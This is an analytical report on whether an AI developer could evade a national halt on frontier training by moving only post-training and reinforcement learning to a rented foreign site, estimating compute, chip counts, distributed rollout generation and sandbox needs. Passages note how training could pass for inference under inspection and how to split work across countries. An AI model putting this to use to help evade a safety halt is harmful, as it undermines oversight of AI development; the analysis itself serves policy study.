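# Moving only post-training and reinforcement learning abroad during a halt on AI development

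## The proposal to move only post-training, and the claims it rests on

A halt on frontier AI development is a binding order or agreement to stop some or all training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose a government imposes one on a developer that has just finished pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of building a new model. The developer has a file of about a trillion numbers that, once loaded onto chips, lets a computer continue almost any text. The model works poorly as an assistant and even worse as an agent, and the training that would change this is now illegal at home. The managers therefore consider copying the file to a rented data centre in another country and doing only the remaining training there, using reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and improves from its scores.

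The case is hypothetical, though companies already do something close to it for other reasons. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), and Chinese firms there typically lease from non-Chinese owners. On a much smaller scale, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal. These firms wanted chips that US export controls deny them in China. Because their own government had not told them to stop, the precedent is weak evidence about what happens when the home state objects, though it is good evidence that a developer can rent a foreign site.

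### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. Pretraining sets these numbers. The developer feeds the network a huge corpus split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network predicts the next token, and software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this process for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 models, the larger of which was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

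Pretraining produces a base model, which already holds a great deal of knowledge. Given only a few worked examples in the prompt, DeepSeek's larger base model scored 90.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 64.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

That model is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. In each layer, a routing step picks six of 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert always runs. The model's 1.6 trillion total parameters determine how much memory it takes up and how large a file would have to cross a border. The amount of arithmetic it needs depends on its active parameters, the 49 billion used to process any one token.

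That arithmetic is in FLOP, each of which is one operation on a chip. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at six FLOP per active parameter per token, which for the larger DeepSeek model gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10^25 FLOP. An H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a standard unit, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training runs achieve only a fraction of that peak speed, called utilisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI, assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek run would take 10,000 H100s about 45 days at 25% utilisation, while the same number of FLOP would take nearly four months at 10%. Comparing the phases by FLOP alone can therefore understate the chip time that reinforcement learning needs.

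Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the desired answers or behaviour. This works in much the same way as pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller and more carefully chosen.

Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a way to score answers, but no example answers. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A scoring program, or a model acting as judge, grades the rollouts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The task, the tools and the scoring program make up the environment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a common kind of programming environment, which engineers build by taking a real software project with a known fault,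 putting it in a sealed container and adding tests that fail until someone repairs the fault. The model solves the task if its patch makes those tests pass without breaking any others. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub to train its earlier V3.2 model. Other environments are imitation websites, often costing about $20,000 each, on which a model learns to click through tasks such as ordering food.

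Agentic training is RL on tasks that take many steps. The coding-tool company Cursor describes the process in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The model receives a task and a codebase. It chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, gets the result, and chooses the next action based on everything so far. A long task can take hundreds of steps. The reward depends on whether the resulting code is correct, succinct and well engineered. For each task, Cursor samples a group of rollouts, or attempts, and judges each one by how it compares with the others.

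Developers also combine and repeat these phases. DeepSeek starts from one base model and trains a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL. It then trains a single model to imitate all the specialists.

Only the parameter file and the software that loads it need to pass from pretraining to post-training. At one byte per parameter, the larger DeepSeek model takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The corpus and the pretraining cluster can stay where they are. The developer can also change between phases. Cursor started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese lab Moonshot with 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters.

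Before starting RL, Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 more next-token training on a large body of data, mostly code. This step is called continued pretraining, or mid-training when it comes before RL. In a trial on a smaller model, Cursor found that the better the model predicted code after this step, the higher the reward it later reached in RL. A developer abroad would probably want to include this step too. Continued pretraining comes after the base model is finished but works the same way as pretraining, so anyone drafting a halt has to decide whether to count it as pretraining or post-training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that defines any training run after pretraining as post-training.

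### Other ways of going abroad

Moving only post-training abroad is a much smaller step than what people usually mean by an AI company "leaving." Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes a company that takes its chips, employees, money and intellectual property out of the country to escape the government's leverage. A developer that moves only post-training keeps its headquarters, most of its staff and most of its chips at home. This makes the move cheaper and less noticeable, but the home government can still seize much of the company's property and prosecute many of its people.

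A developer could instead remain based in its home country and move its whole training pipeline abroad, including pretraining. The Chinese firms in Southeast Asia are the closest example. This would let a developer under a halt train a new and better base model, but it would need a site big enough for pretraining. Moving only post-training avoids the need for a site that large, but the developer must keep using the base model it already has.

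Companies also run finished models abroad to answer customers' requests. This doesn't change the models, so a halt on training doesn't cover it unless the terms of the halt include it. Governments can restrict finished models by other means. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers in June 2026, after the US government put export controls on them.

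Much of the computing in RL training goes into generating rollouts (the model's attempts at tasks), which is the same work as answering customers. Training differs in that the developer then scores the attempts and updates the model's parameters. An inspector who can see only that the chips are busy may struggle to tell whether the developer is training a model or just running it.

### The argument in four claims

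The case for thinking that the narrow move would work comes down to four claims.

1. Post-training takes much less computation than pretraining. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pretraining computation for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably less than that for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They also describe labs bent on raising the RL share, so these figures may not last. The evidence is under "How much computation post-training takes".

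2. A suitable site is therefore easier to find. A smaller job needs fewer chips, and Epoch AI notes that the top labs leave a lot of the world's AI computing capacity unused. Politics could still narrow the choice. In November 2026 President Trump threatened US companies that build AI data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax", though Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of enforcement. "What a post-training site needs" covers chips, networks and the rest.

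3. Large capability gains remain available on a fixed base model. The best-known example is OpenAI, which according to Kourabi and Patel built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and so drew 18 months of progress from post-training alone. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI put post-training first because an extra dollar went further there. "Capability gains on an unchanged base model" examines the record, and "How the base model limits further gains" asks where such gains run out.

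4. The halt's terms, or the state's authority, would not reach the work. Either failure would do. The text of a halt might cover only pretraining, or only runs above a size that post-training stays under. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes this more than a drafting quibble, with its finding that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft leans on the idea that capability comes mainly from scaling up pretraining. Alternatively, the text might cover the work while the state has no practical means of stopping it on foreign soil. The wording is the subject of "Which halts would cover post-training", and enforcement that of "Whether a move abroad escapes the home state's authority".

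Together, the claims imply that models would keep getting more capable at a rented site abroad after the government ordered training to stop.

The proposal would weaken in a different way depending on which claim is false. If post-training needs a cluster as large as pretraining does, the developer might as well move the whole pipeline. If more post-training can improve a fixed base model only a little, developers could still get around the halt, but it would hardly matter. If the halt does cover post-training, and the state can punish the company and its suppliers at home, then moving the work abroad would be an offence. Some developers would still do it, but far fewer than would use a legal loophole, because their lawyers could not recommend it.

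The argument also needs post-training to take little computation and produce large gains in the same model. Kourabi and Patel attribute OpenAI's progress to post-training and to more computation for RL, so the examples that best support the third claim may be poor examples of the first. The 5% share comes from one company and the 18 months of gains from another, so together they do not show that 5% of the computation is enough for large gains.

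Even if all four claims hold, moving post-training abroad could weaken a halt only slightly or a great deal. "How much a halt loses if post-training continues abroad" discusses the size of this effect, and "What the evidence supports" gives the overall judgement.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, holds that the US executive branch could block a frontier company's departure and probably would, which counts against the fourth claim to the extent that the same powers cover a smaller move. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the race to superintelligence, think post-training needs its own limit, which their draft treaty sets lower than the limit for other training. They believe that drafting can close much of the leak.

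In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. None of these reasons depends on post-training moving abroad, though if enough of it moved, that would strengthen his claim that a halt is infeasible. Amodei does want a slower pace, and Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model. The delay leaves open how far a company can still get with the base models it already has.

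## How much computation post-training takes

The first claim, that post-training takes much less computation than pretraining, is true of supervised fine-tuning. It was also true of most of the reinforcement learning (RL) that developers did up to early 2025. Since then, some developers have lengthened their RL runs so much that post-training takes more computation than pretraining the base model. RL also uses less of each chip's capacity than pretraining does, so it needs more chip time for the same amount of computation.

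### What one token costs

When a language model reads a token, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. According to Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Adding the two gives the 6 FLOP per active parameter per token used in the rule of thumb for pretraining.

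Supervised fine-tuning takes the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token as pretraining, and it needs little computation only because the dataset is small. DeepSeek's R1, a model released in January 2025 that writes out long reasoning before it answers, went through a fine-tuning stage with about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* assumes about 8,000 tokens per example, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. Two passes over them would take about a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

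In RL, the model generates the text it learns from. Generating a token takes a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual 6, for a total of 8. Many recipes also use a reference model, a frozen earlier copy that reads the same text so that the training software can penalise the new model for drifting too far from the copy. This adds another 2, bringing the total to 10. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes such a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty or none at all can work better for some subjects, such as mathematics, so a developer can sometimes omit the penalty and avoid the reference model's 2 FLOP.

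These formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimates that in DeepSeek-V3, attention takes about as much arithmetic as the parameters do once the text passes 5,000 tokens, which doubles the factor for generation from 2 to 4. Newer designs have reduced the arithmetic needed for long texts. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger V4 model (V4-Pro) needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 at a million tokens of text.

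Grading the model's attempts can also add to the computation. Running a test suite takes almost no time on AI chips. But for tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek has the V4 model itself grade the attempts against a written rubric, and every token of that grading takes computation. DeepSeek also uses RL to make the model a better grader.

### Why the number of attempts matters most

A generated token takes only a third to two-thirds more computation than a pretraining token. How much computation RL takes therefore depends mainly on how many tokens the model has to generate, and most methods need many attempts at every task.

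The reason is how the software uses scores to update the model. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its score minus the average score of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four succeed, scoring 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the text of the successes more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing about solving the problem, even though the developer used computation to generate all 16.

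Hard tasks take even more computation. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16. The developer can skip such problems or run more attempts, but a model has the most to gain from problems at the edge of its ability.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by RL alone. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Epoch AI estimated from DeepSeek's graphs that the average attempt was around 4,000 tokens long. That gives roughly 21 billion generated tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining. At 8 FLOP per token for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, the RL took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in pretraining.

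Agentic training uses far longer attempts, or rollouts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, each with a reward computed over the whole rollout, which may tell the model very little about which decision was bad. Cursor tries to get more out of each rollout by adding hints where the model went wrong, which suggests that long rollouts have come to require a lot of computation.

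A 100,000-token rollout on a model the size of V4-Pro would take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would need about seven minutes for this, which would cost about 20 cents at a rental price of $2 an hour. Redwood Research similarly estimates $0.10 to $1 for each long rollout. It guesses that a developer might make 100 to 1,000 rollouts for one hard software task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. A reader commented that this was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even at Redwood's prices, one pass over the 24,667 GitHub tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2 would cost between $250,000 and $25 million if all of them were hard.

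Developers also repeat the whole process, so a total for post-training has to include every run. DeepSeek's V4 needed more than ten specialist models, each with its own RL run. The final model is then trained to imitate them. It generates text, a specialist processes that text, and the final model is trained to match the specialist's predictions. This step also takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter per token.

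Small post-training projects need little computation. *Glasseek* (2026) describes training a search agent from a model with 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took about 240 GPU-hours. RL took about 1,536 GPU-hours, on 32 GPUs over two days, for 12,800 rollouts. Even in this small project, RL used more than six times as much computation as fine-tuning. Renting the hardware for both would cost a few thousand dollars.

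### From FLOP to chips

A developer that wants to train abroad rents chips for a period of time, so it is useful to compare amounts of computation in chips. One example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb.

Suppose that RL takes a tenth of this, 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 8 FLOP per token for each of the model's 49 billion active parameters, that is enough for 2.5 trillion generated tokens, or 25 million rollouts of 100,000 tokens each. The ratio of RL to pretraining computation depends on how many tokens are generated in RL compared with how many are used in pretraining. The number of parameters cancels out, because it scales the computation in both phases equally.

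At peak speed, an H100 would do 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 60 days. It would do 1.5 × 10^21 at 30% utilisation, a reasonable figure for pretraining, and 5.1 × 10^20 at 10%, a reasonable figure for RL. Dividing each stage's total computation by the FLOP one H100 would do at that stage's utilisation gives about 6,300 H100s for pretraining and 1,900 for RL.

So a tenfold gap in FLOP becomes roughly a threefold gap in chips. It is still much easier to find a site with 1,900 chips to use than one with 6,300. But the gap closes once RL takes a third as many FLOP as pretraining, and above that point RL needs more chips than pretraining does.

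### Why reinforcement learning wastes chip time

Utilisation falls in RL mainly because of how models generate text. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and memory is slow. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives figures for the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second but read only 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it has to do around 200 operations for every byte it reads to be fully used.

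In pretraining this is easy, because the text already exists and the chip can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once. In generation, each rollout supplies only one new token at a time, because the model must choose each token before it can start on the next. The developer can compensate by generating many rollouts at once, and according to the LessWrong discussion, a single large multiplication needs 600 or more. Mixture-of-experts models need many more, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In V4-Pro a routed expert handles one token in 64 on average, so giving every expert 600 tokens would take nearly 40,000 simultaneous rollouts. DeepSeek eases the problem by storing the experts' parameters in four bits each during rollouts, so the chip has less data to fetch.

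Chips also sit idle for part of a training run. R1-Zero generated its attempts in rounds of 8,192, and 650 rounds took 198 hours, or 18 minutes each. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's public service produced about 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, an attempt that ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes, however many chips the company owned. Many of its chips were probably idle while the last few attempts finished. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor reduces this waiting by generating attempts and training the model at the same time on separate groups of machines, and by updating the model's parameters partway through an attempt.

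How low utilisation actually goes is poorly known. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5% to 20% for RL in the main text of their article for Epoch AI, but 1% to 10% in the appendix that sets out the same calculation. The choice makes a great difference to the V4-Pro example, in which pretraining at 30% utilisation needs 6,300 chips:

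| Utilisation in RL | H100s for RL over 60 days | Share of pretraining FLOP at which RL needs as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 950 | 67% |
| 10% | 1,900 | 33% |
| 5% | 3,800 | 17% |
| 2% | 9,500 | 7% |
| 1% | 18,900 | 3% |

At 2% utilisation, RL with a tenth of pretraining's FLOP needs 50% more chips than pretraining. But if pretraining ran at only 15% utilisation, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, it would need 12,600 chips, and RL at 10% utilisation would need that many only if it used two-thirds as many FLOP as pretraining.

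DeepSeek has published enough about R1-Zero for a rough check. The run used 101,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. If it took 6 × 10^21 FLOP, utilisation was about 2%, compared with about 35% for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The R1-Zero estimate would double if the average attempt was twice as long as Epoch AI thought. On the original estimate, R1-Zero's RL took 0.2% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining but 3.8% as much chip time. The run was small, with only 512 attempts per step, and larger batches and newer software should raise utilisation. Still, the lower range in Denain and Wu's appendix is well within what has happened in practice.

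It also shows how far off FLOP estimates can be. Before DeepSeek disclosed its settings, Epoch AI assumed 65,536 attempts per step and estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the main RL phase, about a hundred times what the disclosed settings imply. Epoch AI also assumed too high a utilisation, having dismissed the possibility that it was as low as 5%. Its cost estimate for R1 was much closer, at about $1 million against the $294,000 DeepSeek later reported, because the first error raised the estimate and the second lowered it. In a later article written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, Epoch AI puts the compute for R1-Zero's RL at one-fifth of that for the base model's pretraining, which matches the old estimate but is not supported by the disclosed settings.

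### What developers have disclosed

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of all training computation, according to the same article. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that model's full training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Post-training took 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2% of the time spent on pretraining. The true amount of computation was somewhat higher, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1-series models, and the 5,000 hours cannot include their training.

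R1 itself took 147,000 H800-hours, including R1-Zero and the creation of fine-tuning data. DeepSeek converts this to $294,000 at $2 an hour. V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours, so R1 added 5.5% to both the chip-hours and the cost. This is the best-documented case, and it strongly supports the first claim, because DeepSeek needed only that much more to turn an ordinary base model into one of the leading reasoning models of its day.

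Other developers were in a similar position in early 2025. In a passage from that January, quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise, Anthropic's Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL because the method was so new. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small compared with spending on pretraining, and asked what kept the two from being equal.

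xAI was the first to say that they had. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), an announcement from July of that year, states that the company used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4 received ten times as much RL computation as Grok 3. xAI gave no figure in FLOP, chip-hours or money, and "scale" could refer to any of them, or merely to the number of chips. If RL took as many chip-hours as pretraining but ran at a third of the utilisation, it took a third as many FLOP. Either way, on that reading, a developer that moved it abroad would have saved nothing on the size of the site.

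DeepSeek was still using far less computation for post-training at the end of 2025. For V3.2 it reports a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", but it doesn't define "cost", which seems to mean money or chip-hours. If the comparison is with V3's pretraining, the budget was more than 266,000 H800-hours, nearly twice what R1 took. DeepSeek presents this as a large increase and says too little post-training is part of the reason open-weight models are weak at hard tasks.

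Before its post-training, V3.2 also went through continued pretraining on about 944 billion tokens, 6% of the number used in V3's original pretraining. A developer that wanted to include this step would need more computation, although the step should run at the higher utilisation of pretraining.

The highest ratios come from Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's base model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation in the final model came from the base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's own training made up the rest, so it used about three times as much computation as the pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026 on the same base, *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share as 85%. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer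 2.5* takes the same number from a chart by Cursor and divides the remaining 15% equally between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. On those figures, Cursor's training used 5.7 times as much computation as Moonshot had put into the base.

The 75% and 85% figures are uncertain, partly because none of these reports specifies whether Cursor was counting FLOP or chip-hours. Cursor's own training of both models included continued pretraining, so RL's share is lower than these figures by an unknown amount. Cursor also has a motive to stress its own part, since it wants to show that its product is more than a relabelled Chinese model.

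The newsletter Signal to Noise claimed in February 2026 that 80% of the computation for training frontier models now goes to post-training. That falls between the two Composer figures, but the passage cites no source, so it is weak evidence. It does seem clear that the share has risen quickly. In its article with Google DeepMind's staff, Epoch AI estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate, RL that began at 5% of pretraining computation would overtake it within seven months if pretraining computation stayed constant. No company could sustain that growth for long, because it would soon run out of chips.

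Applying each ratio to V4-Pro roughly indicates the site a developer would need. In the ranges below, the lower figure is for a ratio of chip-hours. The higher figure is for a ratio of FLOP, with all the added training at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 30%.

| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Unit disclosed | H100s for 60 days at that ratio on V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% | Chip-hours | 12 |
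| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5.5% | Chip-hours and money | 350 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | "Pretraining scale" | None | 6,300 to 18,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | More than 10% | "Cost" | More than 630 to 1,900 |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About 3 times | Computation, unspecified | 18,900 to 56,800 |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | About 5.7 times | Computation, unspecified | 35,700 to 107,000 |

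### Where the claim holds

Post-training needs fewer chips than pretraining for fine-tuning of any kind, for RL on small models, and for RL on large models up to roughly the budget of DeepSeek-V3.2. This isn't true of runs like Composer 2.5, where the later training is larger than pretraining by any measure. Between these cases, it depends on utilisation. If pretraining runs at 30% utilisation, an RL run that takes a tenth as many FLOP needs fewer chips as long as its own utilisation stays above 3%. An RL run that takes a third as many FLOP has to stay above 10%, which is the top of the lower range that Denain and Wu give.

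A high ratio can also reflect a modest base model. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model than Kimi K2.5 from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation as before. Cursor's share of the computation for Composer 2.5 is less than a tenth of that run's total. The hypothetical developer has just pretrained a new frontier model, so its base model is unusually large. If it generated no more RL tokens than its competitors do, its RL would use little computation compared with its pretraining. But each token would take more computation because the model has more active parameters, so the site might still have to be large.

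The developer can also use fewer chips for longer. A site with 1,900 H100s at 10% utilisation would do 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP of RL in 18 months, nearly as many as V4-Pro's pretraining took. The same site would need between three and nine years to reach Composer 2.5's ratio on V4-Pro. A small foreign site is therefore enough for a run like R1's or V3.2's, or for a more ambitious run done slowly, but it could not keep pace with competitors who train on the scale that Cursor reports.

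## What a post-training site needs

The second claim is that a site for post-training is easier to find than one for pretraining. This is mostly true of the hardware. RL divides into jobs that can run in different buildings or even different countries, and only one of those jobs needs a large group of closely connected chips. Reliable test environments and enough chip time for the experiments before a final run are harder to get.

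### How asynchronous reinforcement learning divides the work

*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes the basic loop of an RL system from the company RadixArk. One group of chips holds the current model and generates rollouts. Another group, the trainer, collects the rollouts and their scores, calculates how each parameter should change, and updates the model. The trainer then sends the new parameters to the generating chips, which use them for the next rollouts.

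In the simplest version, generation and training take turns, so each group of chips has to wait for the other. Asynchronous RL avoids most of this waiting. The generating chips put finished rollouts into a buffer and the trainer takes a batch whenever it is ready, so both groups work all the time. Miles can run asynchronously only if generation and training use separate chips. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same separation for another large language model.

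The drawback is that some rollouts are out of date. The trainer may update the parameters several times while the model works on a long task, so it learns from text that an older version of the model wrote. Training becomes unstable if the versions are too far apart, according to *GAC* (2026), which proposes a way to steady it. Miles discards a group of rollouts if more than a set number of updates have passed since the model wrote the oldest part of the group. The Solar developers also limit how out of date rollouts can be. In both systems, the generating chips pause briefly at each update to load the new parameters, and half-finished rollouts then continue with the new model.

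Developers adopted this design to keep their chips busy, but it also allows the generating chips to be far from the trainer. Cursor did this on a commercial scale for its coding model Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Cursor ran the trainer, and Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

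After each training step, Cursor's trainer uploaded the parameter changes to shared cloud storage. Each Fireworks cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the new model, with no direct link to the trainer. One step of RL changes the parameters only slightly, so for a model with a trillion parameters the changes compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". Five gigabytes would take four seconds to send on a 10-gigabit line, whereas the whole model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 14 minutes. Ordinary internet capacity is enough to send the changes, and a few seconds' delay matters little when a training step takes minutes.

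### Which chips need fast connections

A trillion-parameter model is far too large for one chip, so the trainer's software gives different chips different layers and experts, and often splits a single multiplication among several chips. The chips then have to exchange results many times in every training step.

*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026) measures how long this takes. For the study, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research institute separate from DeepSeek, trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In the run that the team profiled, communication took 52.2% of device time: 25.2% for combining partial results, 19.2% for passing results between groups of layers, and 7.6% for sending tokens to the right experts. Much of the 19.2% was spent waiting, because some groups of chips had more work than others. The team used a Huawei system built for fast communication between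 chips, and the same exchanges would take much longer on an ordinary data-centre network.

Generating rollouts is less demanding. Each copy of the model needs several chips with fast links between them. For V4-Pro at one byte per parameter, that means at least 20 H100s, plus more for working memory. But separate copies don't need to exchange data, so a developer can put a few servers in one city and a few dozen in another. Companies that serve models to customers already spread out their servers this way.

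*DORA* (2026) reports that generation takes 50% to 80% of each step in systems where the phases take turns. If chips were divided in the same proportion as time, a run using 1,900 H100s would need 380 to 950 of them in one cluster for the trainer. The developer could rent the rest as inference capacity, meaning chips set up to run models.

That market is large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Fireworks' volume at over 40 trillion tokens a day. An RL run on V4-Pro with a tenth of pretraining's FLOP would generate 2.5 trillion tokens over 60 days, or about 42 billion a day, a thousandth of Fireworks' volume. This comparison understates the run's share of chip time, since most of Fireworks' tokens are probably input, which takes less chip time than generating new text. But even if the models on Fireworks generate only one token in 50, the run's daily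 output would be around 5% of theirs.

A developer would need a provider's active cooperation to serve a model for RL, because the provider has to load new parameters after every step and return more than text. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny rounding differences between the provider's software and the trainer's can send a token to different experts, so the trainer learns from a different calculation than the one that produced the token. To prevent this, Fireworks returned a list of the experts chosen for every token, and Cursor's trainer used the same ones.

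The developer would also have to give the provider its model. Cursor risked little by doing this, because anyone could already download the model it started from. A developer with a secret new base model would be handing over its most valuable asset, possibly to several companies in several countries. The leading labs already let large cloud companies run their finished models, so they might trust Microsoft or Amazon with a new base model, but probably not an obscure foreign data centre.

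### Memory for the model and its optimiser

The trainer's cluster also has a minimum size, because training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual training method, AdamW, keeps a precise copy of each parameter and two running averages of its recent changes. These three values, called the optimiser state, take four bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. The working copy of the parameter and its latest calculated change typically take another four bytes, for a total of 16.

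For V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 25.6 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 320 of them could just hold it, with no room for the intermediate results of the calculation. The Ascend chips in the Shenzhen study have 64 gigabytes each, which raises the number to 400.

Developers can work around this limit. The Shenzhen team kept the optimiser state in the servers' ordinary memory and moved it to the chips in pieces, fetching the next piece while the chips updated the current one. The rest would then fit on about 80 H100s. Miles also offers LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the model's own, so the optimiser state is tiny. Cursor chose instead to train all the parameters for Composer 2.

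Newer chips also have more memory. RadixArk ran agentic RL on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using only 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with more than three times an H100's memory. The median step took 263 seconds. RadixArk measured only 30 steps, so this was a test of the system and not a full training run, but it shows that a very small site can hold and train a near-frontier model. How much training such a site could do in a year depends on the amounts of computation in "How much computation post-training takes".

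### Sandboxes and reliable scores

Agentic training also needs many ordinary processors to run sandboxes, the isolated containers or virtual machines in which the model works on its tasks. Each rollout, or attempt at a task, needs its own sandbox, because otherwise it could change files that another rollout is using.

*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also develops coding models. The system starts a sandbox for each rollout, installs the agent software and passes the model's requests to the chips that generate its answers. It then runs the tests, records the score and sends the whole rollout to the trainer. It can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands per cluster and can start more than 500 a second.

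The machines are easy to find. If 30,000 sandboxes need two processor cores each, they would take about 300 large servers, which any big cloud company could supply. Export rules aimed at AI chips probably wouldn't cover these servers. They also don't have to be near the AI chips, as Cursor's four processor regions show.

Getting correct scores out of them is harder. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that Kuaishou's early RL runs often crashed or improved very slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and spent a lot of effort adjusting it. When the team checked a sample of rollouts, it found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

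One cause was that the sandboxes' files nearly filled the host machines' disks, which slowed everything down until tasks timed out, spoiling 6% to 7% of rollouts. Another was a set of system settings that made some scoring programs produce wrong results on a further 6% to 7% of samples. In the worst case, one fault left the model with empty responses for about 40 steps.

Such errors do more harm than just wasting chip time. If the model repairs a program correctly but the sandbox reports a failure, training makes that correct repair less likely. At a 16% failure rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain two or three with a fault. After Kuaishou fixed most of the problems, the error rate fell to under 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

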